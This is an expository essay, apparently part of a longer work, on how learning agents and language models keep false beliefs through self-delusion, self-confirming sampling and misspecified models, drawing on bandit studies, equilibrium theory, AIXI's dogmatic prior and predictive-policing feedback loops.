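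Ortega and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The modelled expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the agent conditioned on its own actions, two of three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid only five times. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first, and all three runs ended mostly on the best one. Three runs are little evidence, but the result can be explained with arithmetic. If the agent conditions on its actions, each pull of a wrong arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to the arm that really is, by six, while a failure to pay divides them by only three.

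*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) repeated this kind of test across many error rates for the expert and the feedback, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps each. A small change in either rate could turn an agent that matched the expert into one that repeated its first, random choice indefinitely and was therefore right in only one trial out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. When the expert made more mistakes, the agent recovered over a wider range of feedback quality, as the two-box arithmetic suggests. An agent that left out the factor P(a | θ) matched the expert at every setting except the one where the feedback was pure noise. Both agents computed their beliefs by exact formulas, so the factor alone accounts for the difference.

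### When the problem vanishes, and how an expert can prevent it

Self-delusion requires a *hidden confounder*, a fact that the agent cannot see and that influences both the expert's actions and their results. If the agent can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no evidence about the location. The choice adds almost no evidence if the agent's observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. Self-delusion also doesn't occur if the expert was as ignorant as the agent, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ.

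A larger network or more recordings will not help, because the expert's choices in the recordings do reveal the prize, and a better predictor learns this more accurately.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method called *counterfactual teaching*. In each episode, the trainer draws θ and shows it to the expert but not to the agent. The agent assigns a probability to each action the expert might take next and draws its own action from those probabilities. This action goes into the agent's memory and determines what happens next. The expert then reveals what it would have done in the agent's place, and the agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The trainer separately penalises the agent's predictions of its observations, using the actual observations.

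In the two-box game, such an agent opens box 1 in many episodes and finds a prize half the time. Its memory contains many choices it made without knowing θ, so the network learns not to treat them as evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network, fully trained in this way, treats its past actions as interventions.

The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can say what to do in any situation the agent gets into. Recordings of an expert cannot replace this. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the agent picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer cannot switch to a recording where the expert opened box 2, because in that one the prize was in box 2. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events has this gap. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, and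 said that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden fact.

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner could see only whether the robot was currently too fast or too slow. The learner could in principle infer the target from recent history, but behavioural cloning, which trains only on the expert's recordings, did worse when given the last five steps than when given the current step alone. DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in situations the learner itself reaches, showed no such sharp decline. Self-delusion would be expected to produce this pattern. However, an expert runner's successive movements are also similar to each other, so a network might learn to copy the previous movement even without self-delusion. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

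### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that the agent can lose the delusion without an expert if developers let the predictor act, record what really happens, and retrain it on those records.

The reason is short. From the expert's recordings, the network learns that the probability of result s after action a is

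Σ_θ P(s | a, θ) P(θ | a)

where P(θ | a) reflects what the expert knew. When the agent acts without that knowledge, θ is independent of a, so the records of its own play follow

Σ_θ P(s | a, θ) P(θ)

For the prize, the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 1/2. A network retrained on its own play correctly learns the second. The proof assumes that the environment draws the hidden fact afresh, independently of the agent's action, and that the recorded results are real. Without real results, retraining can do harm. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a language model's own text ends up in its next training set, learning from it only confirms the model's errors.

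Douglas and colleagues tried this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct setting for the other five varies randomly from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never flip a switch needlessly. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the rest. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished with the last switches.

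In a smaller version with three unknown switches, all initially off, an agent that flips each one once, in turn, has tried four of the eight combinations. A model trained only on the experts still predicts with near certainty that the lock will open.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability of success and the correct one. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and ln 4, or about 1.386, when a model is certain of something with a true probability of one in four. On the 15-switch lock, retraining reduced the divergence from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The agent's forecasts of success became far more accurate, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Learning from the experts first was still worthwhile, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks.

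### Predictor-policy incoherence

A predictor can also be wrong about its own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It affects models that choose actions by *goal-conditioning*, which means predicting what a player would do in a game that ends in success. The hidden confounder is the policy of whoever is acting.

Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The best first choice is a diamond.

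Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. In one game in eight, the player chooses three diamonds, which always wins. Half of all games start with a heart, and half of those win, so one game in four starts with a heart and wins. One third of the winning games therefore start with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A model that imitates winners will open with a heart two times out of three.

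Yet after a diamond, the same model would always choose two more, because no other continuation wins. It avoids the first diamond because the random players usually didn't follow it with two more, although the model itself would. In effect, it holds a false belief about what it will do next.

Retraining on its own winning games corrects this step by step. The model now wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games with a single win-or-lose reward at the end, repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy. The first policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state, because retraining can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

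They tested this at noughts and crosses with a Decision Transformer, a network that learns from games labelled with their results and then produces moves that fit a chosen result. It first trained on all 255,168 possible games. Conditioned on winning, it scored 0.71 on average when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. But the gap between its play with and without the winning condition, the test's measure of incoherence, went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. This does not contradict the theory, since the gap is guaranteed to disappear only in the limit. But because the gap did not shrink overall, the better scores are weak evidence for the proposed cause. Extra practice on won games could have improved play in other ways.

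### After a new shift

Neither experiment changed the game after retraining, and the proof covers only the conditions the agent was retrained in. If the prize was equally likely to be in either box during retraining but is in box 2 nine times out of ten in deployment, the agent will still assign box 1 a probability of 1/2. This error comes from an outdated prior rather than self-delusion, and ordinary feedback can correct it.

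A task that appears in the expert's recordings but not in the retraining is more worrying, because the network may have learned only that its actions aren't evidence about this padlock, rather than that they aren't evidence in general. The delusion could then return on that task.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone who knows the prize's location takes over halfway through and opens a box. That choice is evidence, but an agent that has learned to ignore every choice in its record will miss it. Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend treating an action and its intervened version as two different symbols. This gives the agent many more cases to learn. A history of three yes-or-no events has 8 versions, or 64 if each event may be observed or intervened on.

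Retraining an agent on records of its own actions also brings back the risk of policy confounding, because those records cover fewer situations as the agent settles into habits.

### Language models

A language model's own words are actions and the user's words are observations, but training on web text leads the model to treat both as something a person wrote, often a person who knew more than the text reveals. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its context then contains the claim that Maxwell is the author, and it continues as if a well-informed writer had made that claim. The same mechanism might contribute to language-model agents repeating their earlier errors in long tasks.

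Chat assistants undergo further training on their own outputs, which should weaken the effect if Douglas and colleagues are right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports a very similar effect in such models. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Some of the second prompts also contained fictitious advice attributed to another model.

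When the prompt contained neither the first answer nor any advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. When it could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information, and it never changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

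The model did not just copy whatever answer was presented as its own. Kumaran and colleagues gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, it abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its real answer in place.

Gemma gave its first answer as a single letter, with no working, so it could learn nothing from the letter that it could not get from the question again. Its rise in confidence is therefore unjustified, just as in the two-box game. The case is less clear for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Its earlier answer may be evidence of reasoning that it can no longer see, like the choice of an agent that has forgotten its clue. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for consistency. Researchers could separate the explanations by presenting the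 same first answer as somebody else's and checking whether confidence rises as much.

Contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify when the first answer was hidden, and about twice as far when it was visible. In the two-box illustration, feedback with that much weight would correct the false belief more easily.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes language models that, in bandit tasks, tend to choose whichever action appears most often in their context. Retraining the models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% where an action had appeared up to ten times. Douglas and colleagues would predict a decrease, though the habit did not disappear. The habit also need not come from a false belief. The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but in those cases they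 still chose the best-looking option they had already tried 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21% of the time.

A model's earlier text can steer its choices even when the model can see its whole environment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid, with the full map in every prompt. When they transplanted part of the model's reasoning from one decision into another and made it choose immediately, its choice followed the transplanted reasoning.

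## How a false belief survives when the agent never gathers the evidence against it

One reason to expect an agent's false beliefs to be corrected eventually is that they lead to wrong predictions. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, makes this point when contrasting beliefs with goals: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Training adjusts a network that predicts badly, so it pushes very different networks towards the same accurate picture of the world. It doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as that goal produces good behaviour in the cases that training covers.

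The claim about beliefs works well for a learner that only observes. The coin-predicting network sees the flips whatever it predicts, and it is penalized for every bad forecast. An agent that chooses its own actions gets this feedback only on the actions it takes. It also has beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently, but its observations never test the predictions these beliefs imply. A belief can therefore be right in every case that comes up and wrong in other cases, a situation Yudkowsky attributes only to goals. When a belief leads the agent to choose actions that leave the belief untested, the process is *self-confirming sampling*.

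### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) shows how false beliefs can remain stable among players who repeat a game and learn from what they see. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. The beliefs may still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. Repeating the game doesn't correct these errors, because the players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

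The delivery robot is in such a state, with the courtyard gate in place of the other player. The gate no longer has a lock, but the robot keeps taking the long way and so never finds out.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others would really do. The robot's strategy is not a best reply, since it would use the courtyard if it knew about the lock. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that under certain extra conditions on the players' beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. The untested errors would then not affect what happens. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample that disproves this theorem, so it is harder than it seemed to say when untested errors are harmless.

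Whether a state is self-confirming also depends on how much the players can observe. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes an equilibrium in which each player holds conjectures that the feedback from equilibrium play cannot distinguish from the truth. The paper credits the idea jointly to Battigalli, who introduced it independently in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium". Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of stable outcomes when players also suspect that all their models may be wrong. If the loading bay had a window with a view of the gate, the robot would get the evidence on every trip, and its equilibrium would end without any change in its route.

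### An option the agent never tries

The definition describes a state in which the agent's belief has stopped changing, but not how the agent reaches that state or how much evidence it would need to leave it. A small invented example helps show both.

An agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows that A pays half the time. B pays with probability 0.6, but options like B paid 0.3 on average in training, so the agent's prior for B is Beta(3, 7). This prior has the weight of ten earlier trials, three of them successful. The agent is *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the option with the higher expected payout. It takes A because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. A's payouts provide no evidence about B, so the agent's estimates never change. It will take A forever, and A will pay half the time, as the agent predicts.

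Not much evidence would be enough to change this. After n trials of B, the agent's expected estimate is

(3 + 0.6n) / (10 + n)

which reaches 0.5 after 20 trials. If the agent sent 5% of its steps to B regardless of its estimates, it would need about 400 steps. The trials would even pay for themselves, since 20 trials of B bring in two more payouts on average than 20 trials of A. The agent that never makes them loses 0.1 per step, or 1,000 payouts over 10,000 steps.

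Under a Beta(3, 7) prior, the agent still assigns a probability of about 9% to B paying more than A. But a greedy agent acts only on its average estimates, so this uncertainty doesn't affect its choice.

An agent that plans ahead would take this chance into account, and might still leave B alone. One trial could never change its choice, because even a success would raise its estimate only to 4/11, or 0.36. B's successes would have to outnumber its failures by five before the agent preferred it, and under the prior there is only about a 1% chance that the first five trials all succeed. The agent expects that knowing B's exact rate would gain it an average of just 0.0066 payouts per step, because B is probably worse and the knowledge would then not change its choice. It also expects to lose four payouts by trying B twenty times. Even if those trials revealed B's rate exactly, it would need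 some 600 further steps to expect to recover the loss. A plan that gives up after a few early failures would lose less and be worthwhile sooner. But if the task is short enough, the agent is right, given its prior, not to try B. Its false belief comes from that prior and not from a mistake in reasoning.

Now suppose the agent overestimates B instead. B's true payout rate is only 0.4, but the agent's prior is Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9, so it chooses B from the start. Its expected estimate after n trials is (9 + 0.4n)/(10 + n), which falls to 0.5 after 40 trials, and the agent then switches to A. By then it has received about four fewer payouts than if it had chosen A throughout.

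This agent started with a larger error than the pessimist, 0.5 against 0.3, but corrected it without help because it acted on its false belief. The pessimist also loses about four payouts over the first 40 steps by staying with A, but it keeps losing after that.

The optimist stops choosing B when its estimate of B drops just below 0.5. It still overestimates B, but the error no longer reduces its reward. To switch, it must also keep what it has learned. If its memory were wiped every 30 steps, its estimate would return to 0.9 each time, and it would usually never switch.

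### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

An agent tries the options it overestimates, and the results bring its estimates down. Its underestimates persist because it avoids those options and so gets no results that could raise them. This happens whether the error comes from a bad prior or from bad luck.

Suppose B again succeeds with probability 0.6, and the agent has a uniform prior, so its initial estimate for B is 0.5. It tries B whenever its estimate is at least as high as A's 0.5, so it gives up on B permanently as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. The standard formula for random walks gives the probability that this ever happens as 0.4/0.6, or two in three. Most such agents therefore settle on the worse option for good, even though they tried the better one and started with no bias against it. With the optimistic Beta(9, 1) prior, failures would have to outnumber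 successes by nine, which has a probability of (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%, so early bad luck is much less likely to make the agent give up on B.

Denrell and March named this the *hot stove effect* in 2001, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the expected average of the results collected for every option is at or below the option's true value if the rule for collecting data has two properties. First, other things being equal, a higher average so far never makes the rule less likely to sample that option again. Second, when the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy choice has both properties, and so do several algorithms that explore. The expected average equals the true value only if the number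 of times the rule samples the option does not depend on that option's own results.

An example with three samples shows where the bias comes from. Option A has an average reward of 0.5, and option B has an average reward of 0.6. The agent samples each option once, then takes its third sample from the one that gave the higher reward, or from B if they tie.

- If B's first sample pays, which has probability 0.6, the agent samples B again, and B's final average is 0.8 in expectation.
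- If both first samples fail (probability 0.2), the agent also samples B again, and the expected average is 0.3.
- If B fails and A pays (probability 0.2), the agent never returns to B, and the average stays at 0.

B's expected average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.54, which is 0.06 too low. Nie and colleagues give the general formula for the bias as −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, where μ₁ is the true rate of the option that wins ties and μ₂ is the other's. A's expected average is also too low, by 0.05. Both are too low because the agent takes more samples of an option after a lucky start, which pull its average back towards the true rate, but may take none after an unlucky start.

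They also simulated 500 rounds of choices among three options with average payouts of 2, 1.5 and 1. With the greedy rule, the estimate for the best option stayed too low on average, even in the long run, because in some runs the rule had dropped that option after a poor start. With lil' UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often, the bias for the best option soon vanished. The worse options could remain underestimated, but that affects the agent's choices less.

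The theorem is about averages over many runs, so a single estimate can still be too high, as the learned model's estimate for region 3 was.

Optimistic false beliefs can still be dangerous. Acting on one exposes the error, but the action itself may cause harm. A robot that mistakes a staircase for a ramp will discover its mistake on the first attempt, by falling down the stairs.

### Decoys

In the examples so far, trying A reveals nothing about B. Real options are often related, and an agent that knows how they are related can learn about one by trying another. If a shopkeeper knows that two suppliers share a fixed stock, she can infer from a large delivery by one that the other has little left. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies when such knowledge is enough to keep a greedy agent from getting stuck on a worse option.

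The agent has a list of possible *reward functions*, including the true one. Each function gives the average payout of every option. The agent starts with some warm-up data. It then repeatedly finds the function that best fits all the payouts so far, by least squares, and takes the option that is best under that function.

Suppose there are two options and two functions on the list. The true function is (0.5, 0.8), meaning the first option pays 0.5 on average and the second pays 0.8. The other function is (0.5, 0.2). An agent that believes (0.5, 0.2) takes the first option, and its payouts average 0.5, as both functions predict. It can take that option a million times without learning which function is true.

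Slivkins and colleagues call (0.5, 0.2) a *decoy*. In general, a decoy for the true function f* is another function f_dec on the list, with best option a_dec, such that

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

where a* is the option that is really best. So the decoy is right about the option it recommends and wrong about something better. This is a self-confirming equilibrium with a single agent, and the definition makes it possible to look for one on a list of hypotheses before the agent takes a single step.

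If the true function has no decoy, the problem is *self-identifiable*, which means that once the agent knows an inferior option's true reward, it can tell from the list that the option is inferior. Suppose the agent knows that the two rewards add up to 1.3. This rules out the function (0.5, 0.2), so an agent that finds that the first option's reward is 0.5 can infer that the second's is 0.8 without trying it.

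The main theorem shows that, for any finite list, a greedy agent succeeds for all warm-up data if and only if there is no decoy. Success is measured by *regret*, the payout the agent loses compared with always taking the best option. If the problem is self-identifiable, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, whatever the warm-up data, so the average loss per step approaches zero. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each option, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

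The proof that the greedy agent succeeds relies on every mistake being informative. If the agent keeps taking an inferior option, its average payout from that option gets close to the true value. Any function on the list that gives the option a different value then fits the data worse than the true function, so the agent's best-fitting function must give it the right value. Self-identifiability implies that the option is inferior under that function too, so a greedy agent would not take it again.

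Failure requires two events. The single warm-up sample of each other option must fall close to what the decoy predicts, and the running average of the decoy's option must stay close to its true value at every later step. The events are independent because they involve different options, and each has a positive probability. If both occur, the decoy always fits best.

Slivkins and colleagues guarantee only that this probability is at least e raised to the power −cK/Γ², where K is the number of options, c is a constant, and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the decoy and any other function on the list for any option. With ten options and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000 and the lower bound is practically zero, though the true probability may be much larger.

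In the example with (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2), the probability of getting stuck can be calculated exactly if each option pays 1 or nothing. Only the second option's results distinguish the functions, and the decoy fits better once that option's failures outnumber its successes. If the agent starts with one sample of the second option and stays with that option when the fit is tied, it eventually gets stuck with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. With ten warm-up samples of the second option, the probability falls to about 1.5%. The agent fails by the theorem's standard in both cases, because an agent that gets stuck loses 0.3 per step forever. But the average loss over many agents drops from 0.075 per step to less than 0.005. A developer might well accept that for a cheap, simple system, although the agents that do get stuck would receive no evidence of their error.

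Slivkins and colleagues then checked several standard families of problems. In ordinary bandits whose payouts follow a straight-line rule, a polynomial, or a rule that similar options have similar payouts, nearly every problem has a decoy. When the situation changes from step to step and payouts are a weighted sum of its features, there are no decoys if the features of every option vary enough, because the agent's ordinary choices then reveal all the weights. For example, if rain caused the same delay on every route, the delivery robot could learn how rain affects the courtyard route without taking it. But the gate affects only the courtyard route, so the robot can't learn about it from other routes. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys can arise this way, when one option depends on a weight that affects no other option.

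They also extend the theorem to agents that receive other observations besides rewards, including agents that act over many steps in an episode. A decoy must then match the truth in everything the agent observes while following the decoy's policy, not just in the average reward. Richer observations therefore allow fewer decoys, much as more informative feedback does in Formenti's games.

When greedy choice works, it is mostly because of the structure of the problem. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in self-identifiable problems, any algorithm succeeds if it stops taking options it has identified as inferior. All these results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. If the true hypothesis is missing, the agent can settle into a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, where it acts on the best-fitting of its false hypotheses even though evidence keeps arriving.

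### The dogmatic prior

An agent can keep a false belief even if it accounts for the value of information, which a greedy agent ignores. The most extreme case in the literature is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives each a positive prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward, including any reward it could gain later from what it learns now.

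Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can make even this agent follow almost any fixed routine. The routine, π, can be any policy that a program could carry out. They built an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell, if the agent ever departs from it. A *dogmatic prior* gives this environment a very high probability.

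The arithmetic is short. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected reward per step, with later steps discounted. Choose a small number ε. The prior gives weights in the ratio 1 to ε to the environment with the hell and to the ordinary mixture of all environments. As shares, these are

1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε)

While the agent follows π, the environment with the hell and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions. The likelihood ratio of every observation is 1, so the agent's relative belief in the two never changes. If the agent leaves π, it gets nothing in the environment with the hell and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so the expected value of leaving is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as the expected value of doing so is more than ε.

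With ε = 0.05, the agent believes that deviating from π has about a 95% chance of sending it to hell. It will then stick to any policy π from which it expects more than 0.05 reward per step, even if another policy would give it 0.9. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), applies this to bandits, where a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any option with a nonzero expected payout.

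Unlike an agent that gives the truth a probability of zero, AIXI gives it a positive probability, so evidence could correct its false belief. If AIXI departed from its routine once, the first nonzero reward afterwards would refute its belief in hell, which rules out any such reward. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of actions it does not take. This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky because the false belief does not depend on any lack of intelligence.

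It is less clear how far this result applies to real agents. Leike and Hutter chose the prior to produce the failure, and nobody would train an agent to have it on purpose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. But milder versions are easy to imagine. An operator might tell an agent that a certain command will destroy the database, and if the agent believes this, it has good reason never to run the command. Such warnings are often true, and an agent that tested a true one would destroy the database. The agent behaves the same way and observes the same things whether the warning is true or false, so its own record cannot show which it was given. That evidence has to come from somebody else, or from a test in an environment where a mistake does no harm.

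Yudkowsky's contrast between false beliefs and wrong goals also has some merit. The agent that neglects option B gets less reward than it could, by its own standard, so it has a reason to seek the missing evidence if it is easy enough to get. An agent with the wrong goal has no such reason to seek correction. False beliefs are therefore probably easier to remove than wrong goals, but someone still has to provide the resources to test them.

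### Patrols that follow their own records

Outside the laboratory, software that decides where to send police patrols has a similar problem. Systems such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police and other forces used in the 2010s, forecast crime from records of past incidents. Residents report some of these incidents, and officers on patrol discover others, but only in places where the software has sent them.

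*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to a model with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime. The software's belief about that proportion is the mix of balls in an urn, which holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

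If crime is equally common in both places, patrols should end up evenly divided. In the model, A's share of patrols instead settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls, so with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The system's final belief depends on its first records and on luck, not on the crime rate.

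When the rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols that go to B is certain to approach 100%, although the correct share is about 52%.

That result describes the limit, and with rates this close, convergence is very slow. If we ignore chance and start with one ball of each colour, there are about 2,000 black balls when there are 1,000 red ones, and it takes billions of balls to bring B's share to 90%. In practice, the early records and luck would matter more than the drift towards B.

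Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and the urn has a shorter memory. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with data on Oakland, California, from a 2016 simulation study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and used estimates of drug use to set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The leading area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending every patrol there.

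Residents' reports reduce the error because they arrive from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is, but they do not remove it. Suppose discoveries and reports are weighted equally and both track the true rates. If those rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. If the rates are 10% and 30%, A gets 17.7% instead of 25%. The error is larger when the neighbourhoods' rates differ more, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of patrols with PredPol's own prediction method. The patrol shares varied greatly from run to run and did not settle at the correct values.

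The patrol system's error differs somewhat from the pessimist's error about option B. An agent that overestimates an option and keeps trying it should see its estimate fall. In the urn model, though, extra visits to a neighbourhood raise the estimate, because the system counts incidents without dividing by the number of visits. The system misinterprets the records it has, and then sends fewer patrols to the place where it would need to collect better ones.

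Ensign and colleagues propose a repair that addresses the misreading. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system should discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and only 10% of those in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of new records. Operators can filter the data this way without changing the forecasting software. In simulations with this filter, both the urn and PredPol's method moved close to the correct shares, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

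The repair assumes that discovered and reported incidents follow the true crime rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call crucial. But they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. If officers record minor offences in one neighbourhood and overlook them in the other, neither discarding records in proportion to patrols nor sending more patrols to both places will remove that difference from the data.

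## How a false belief survives when contrary evidence arrives

The patrol software receives new records every day and still gets the answer wrong, because it cannot represent the fact that more visits produce more records. Economists and statisticians study this kind of failure as *misspecified learning*. They define an agent's model as the set of all hypotheses it considers, and call the model misspecified if that set does not include the truth. More evidence can then move the agent from one false hypothesis to another, but never to the true one.

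### The closest of the wrong hypotheses

The simplest case is an agent that only watches. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) give the example of an agent that watches tosses of a fair coin and considers only four possible probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The agent updates by Bayes' rule and in the long run becomes certain that the probability is 0.6.

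The winner is the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth:

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ_y Q(y) ln(Q(y) / Q_θ(y))

Q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and Q_θ(y) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. The divergence measures how strongly, on average, an observation favors the truth over the hypothesis. When the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis 0.6, 0.087 for 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9.

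These small differences add up with every flip. If the agent starts with equal belief in all four hypotheses and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, it favours 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about 10^29 to 1. Berk proved in 1966 that beliefs concentrate on the closest hypotheses, so an agent with a misspecified model can become increasingly certain of something false.

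If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent never settles on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk with no drift, so the agent swings forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

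### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Most agents also influence which data they get. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to them by weighting the divergence by how often the agent takes each action. If σ(a) is the share of the time it takes action a, the measure of fit is

K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) × KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

Actions the agent never takes have no weight. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour σ and a belief such that every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest K.

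In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's belief is exactly right about everything it observes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the belief can be wrong about what the agent observes, provided that no other hypothesis in the agent's model fits better. Formenti points out that the agent's own feedback may therefore contradict the hypotheses it believes. The agent doesn't react to this contradiction, because only an outside analyst considers that the whole model may be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the model contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

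One example is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first test and then watches a second. The two results are independent, and neither praise nor criticism has any effect. But the instructor assumes that a student will repeat the first result, plus or minus the effect of the comment. Because the results are independent, students who did badly on the first test tend to do better on the second, and those who did well tend to do worse. If the instructor criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, criticism appears to raise the next result by 0.8 standard deviations and praise appears to lower it by the same amount, so in equilibrium the instructor is too critical.

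Data from more students will not correct this belief. Praising weak students will not correct it either, because they would also improve and the instructor would credit the praise. If the model were changed slightly, to give the first result less than full weight in predicting the second, the instructor would learn from the same records that comments have no effect.

### An agent that credits its own effort

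The instructor had the data and lacked only the right hypothesis, but an agent can lack both. In an invented example, an agent that puts in effort a during training produces an average output of 0.5a, and the effort reduces its reward by a²/2. Its reward is therefore highest when a = 0.5. The agent models output as θa plus random noise, and it learned in training that θ is 0.5.

Deployment adds a constant 1 to the output, perhaps because another system now does part of the work, so the true average output at effort a is 1 + 0.5a. The best effort is still 0.5, since the agent gets the extra 1 however much effort it makes. But the agent's model has no constant term, so the agent can explain the higher output only by raising its estimate of θ.

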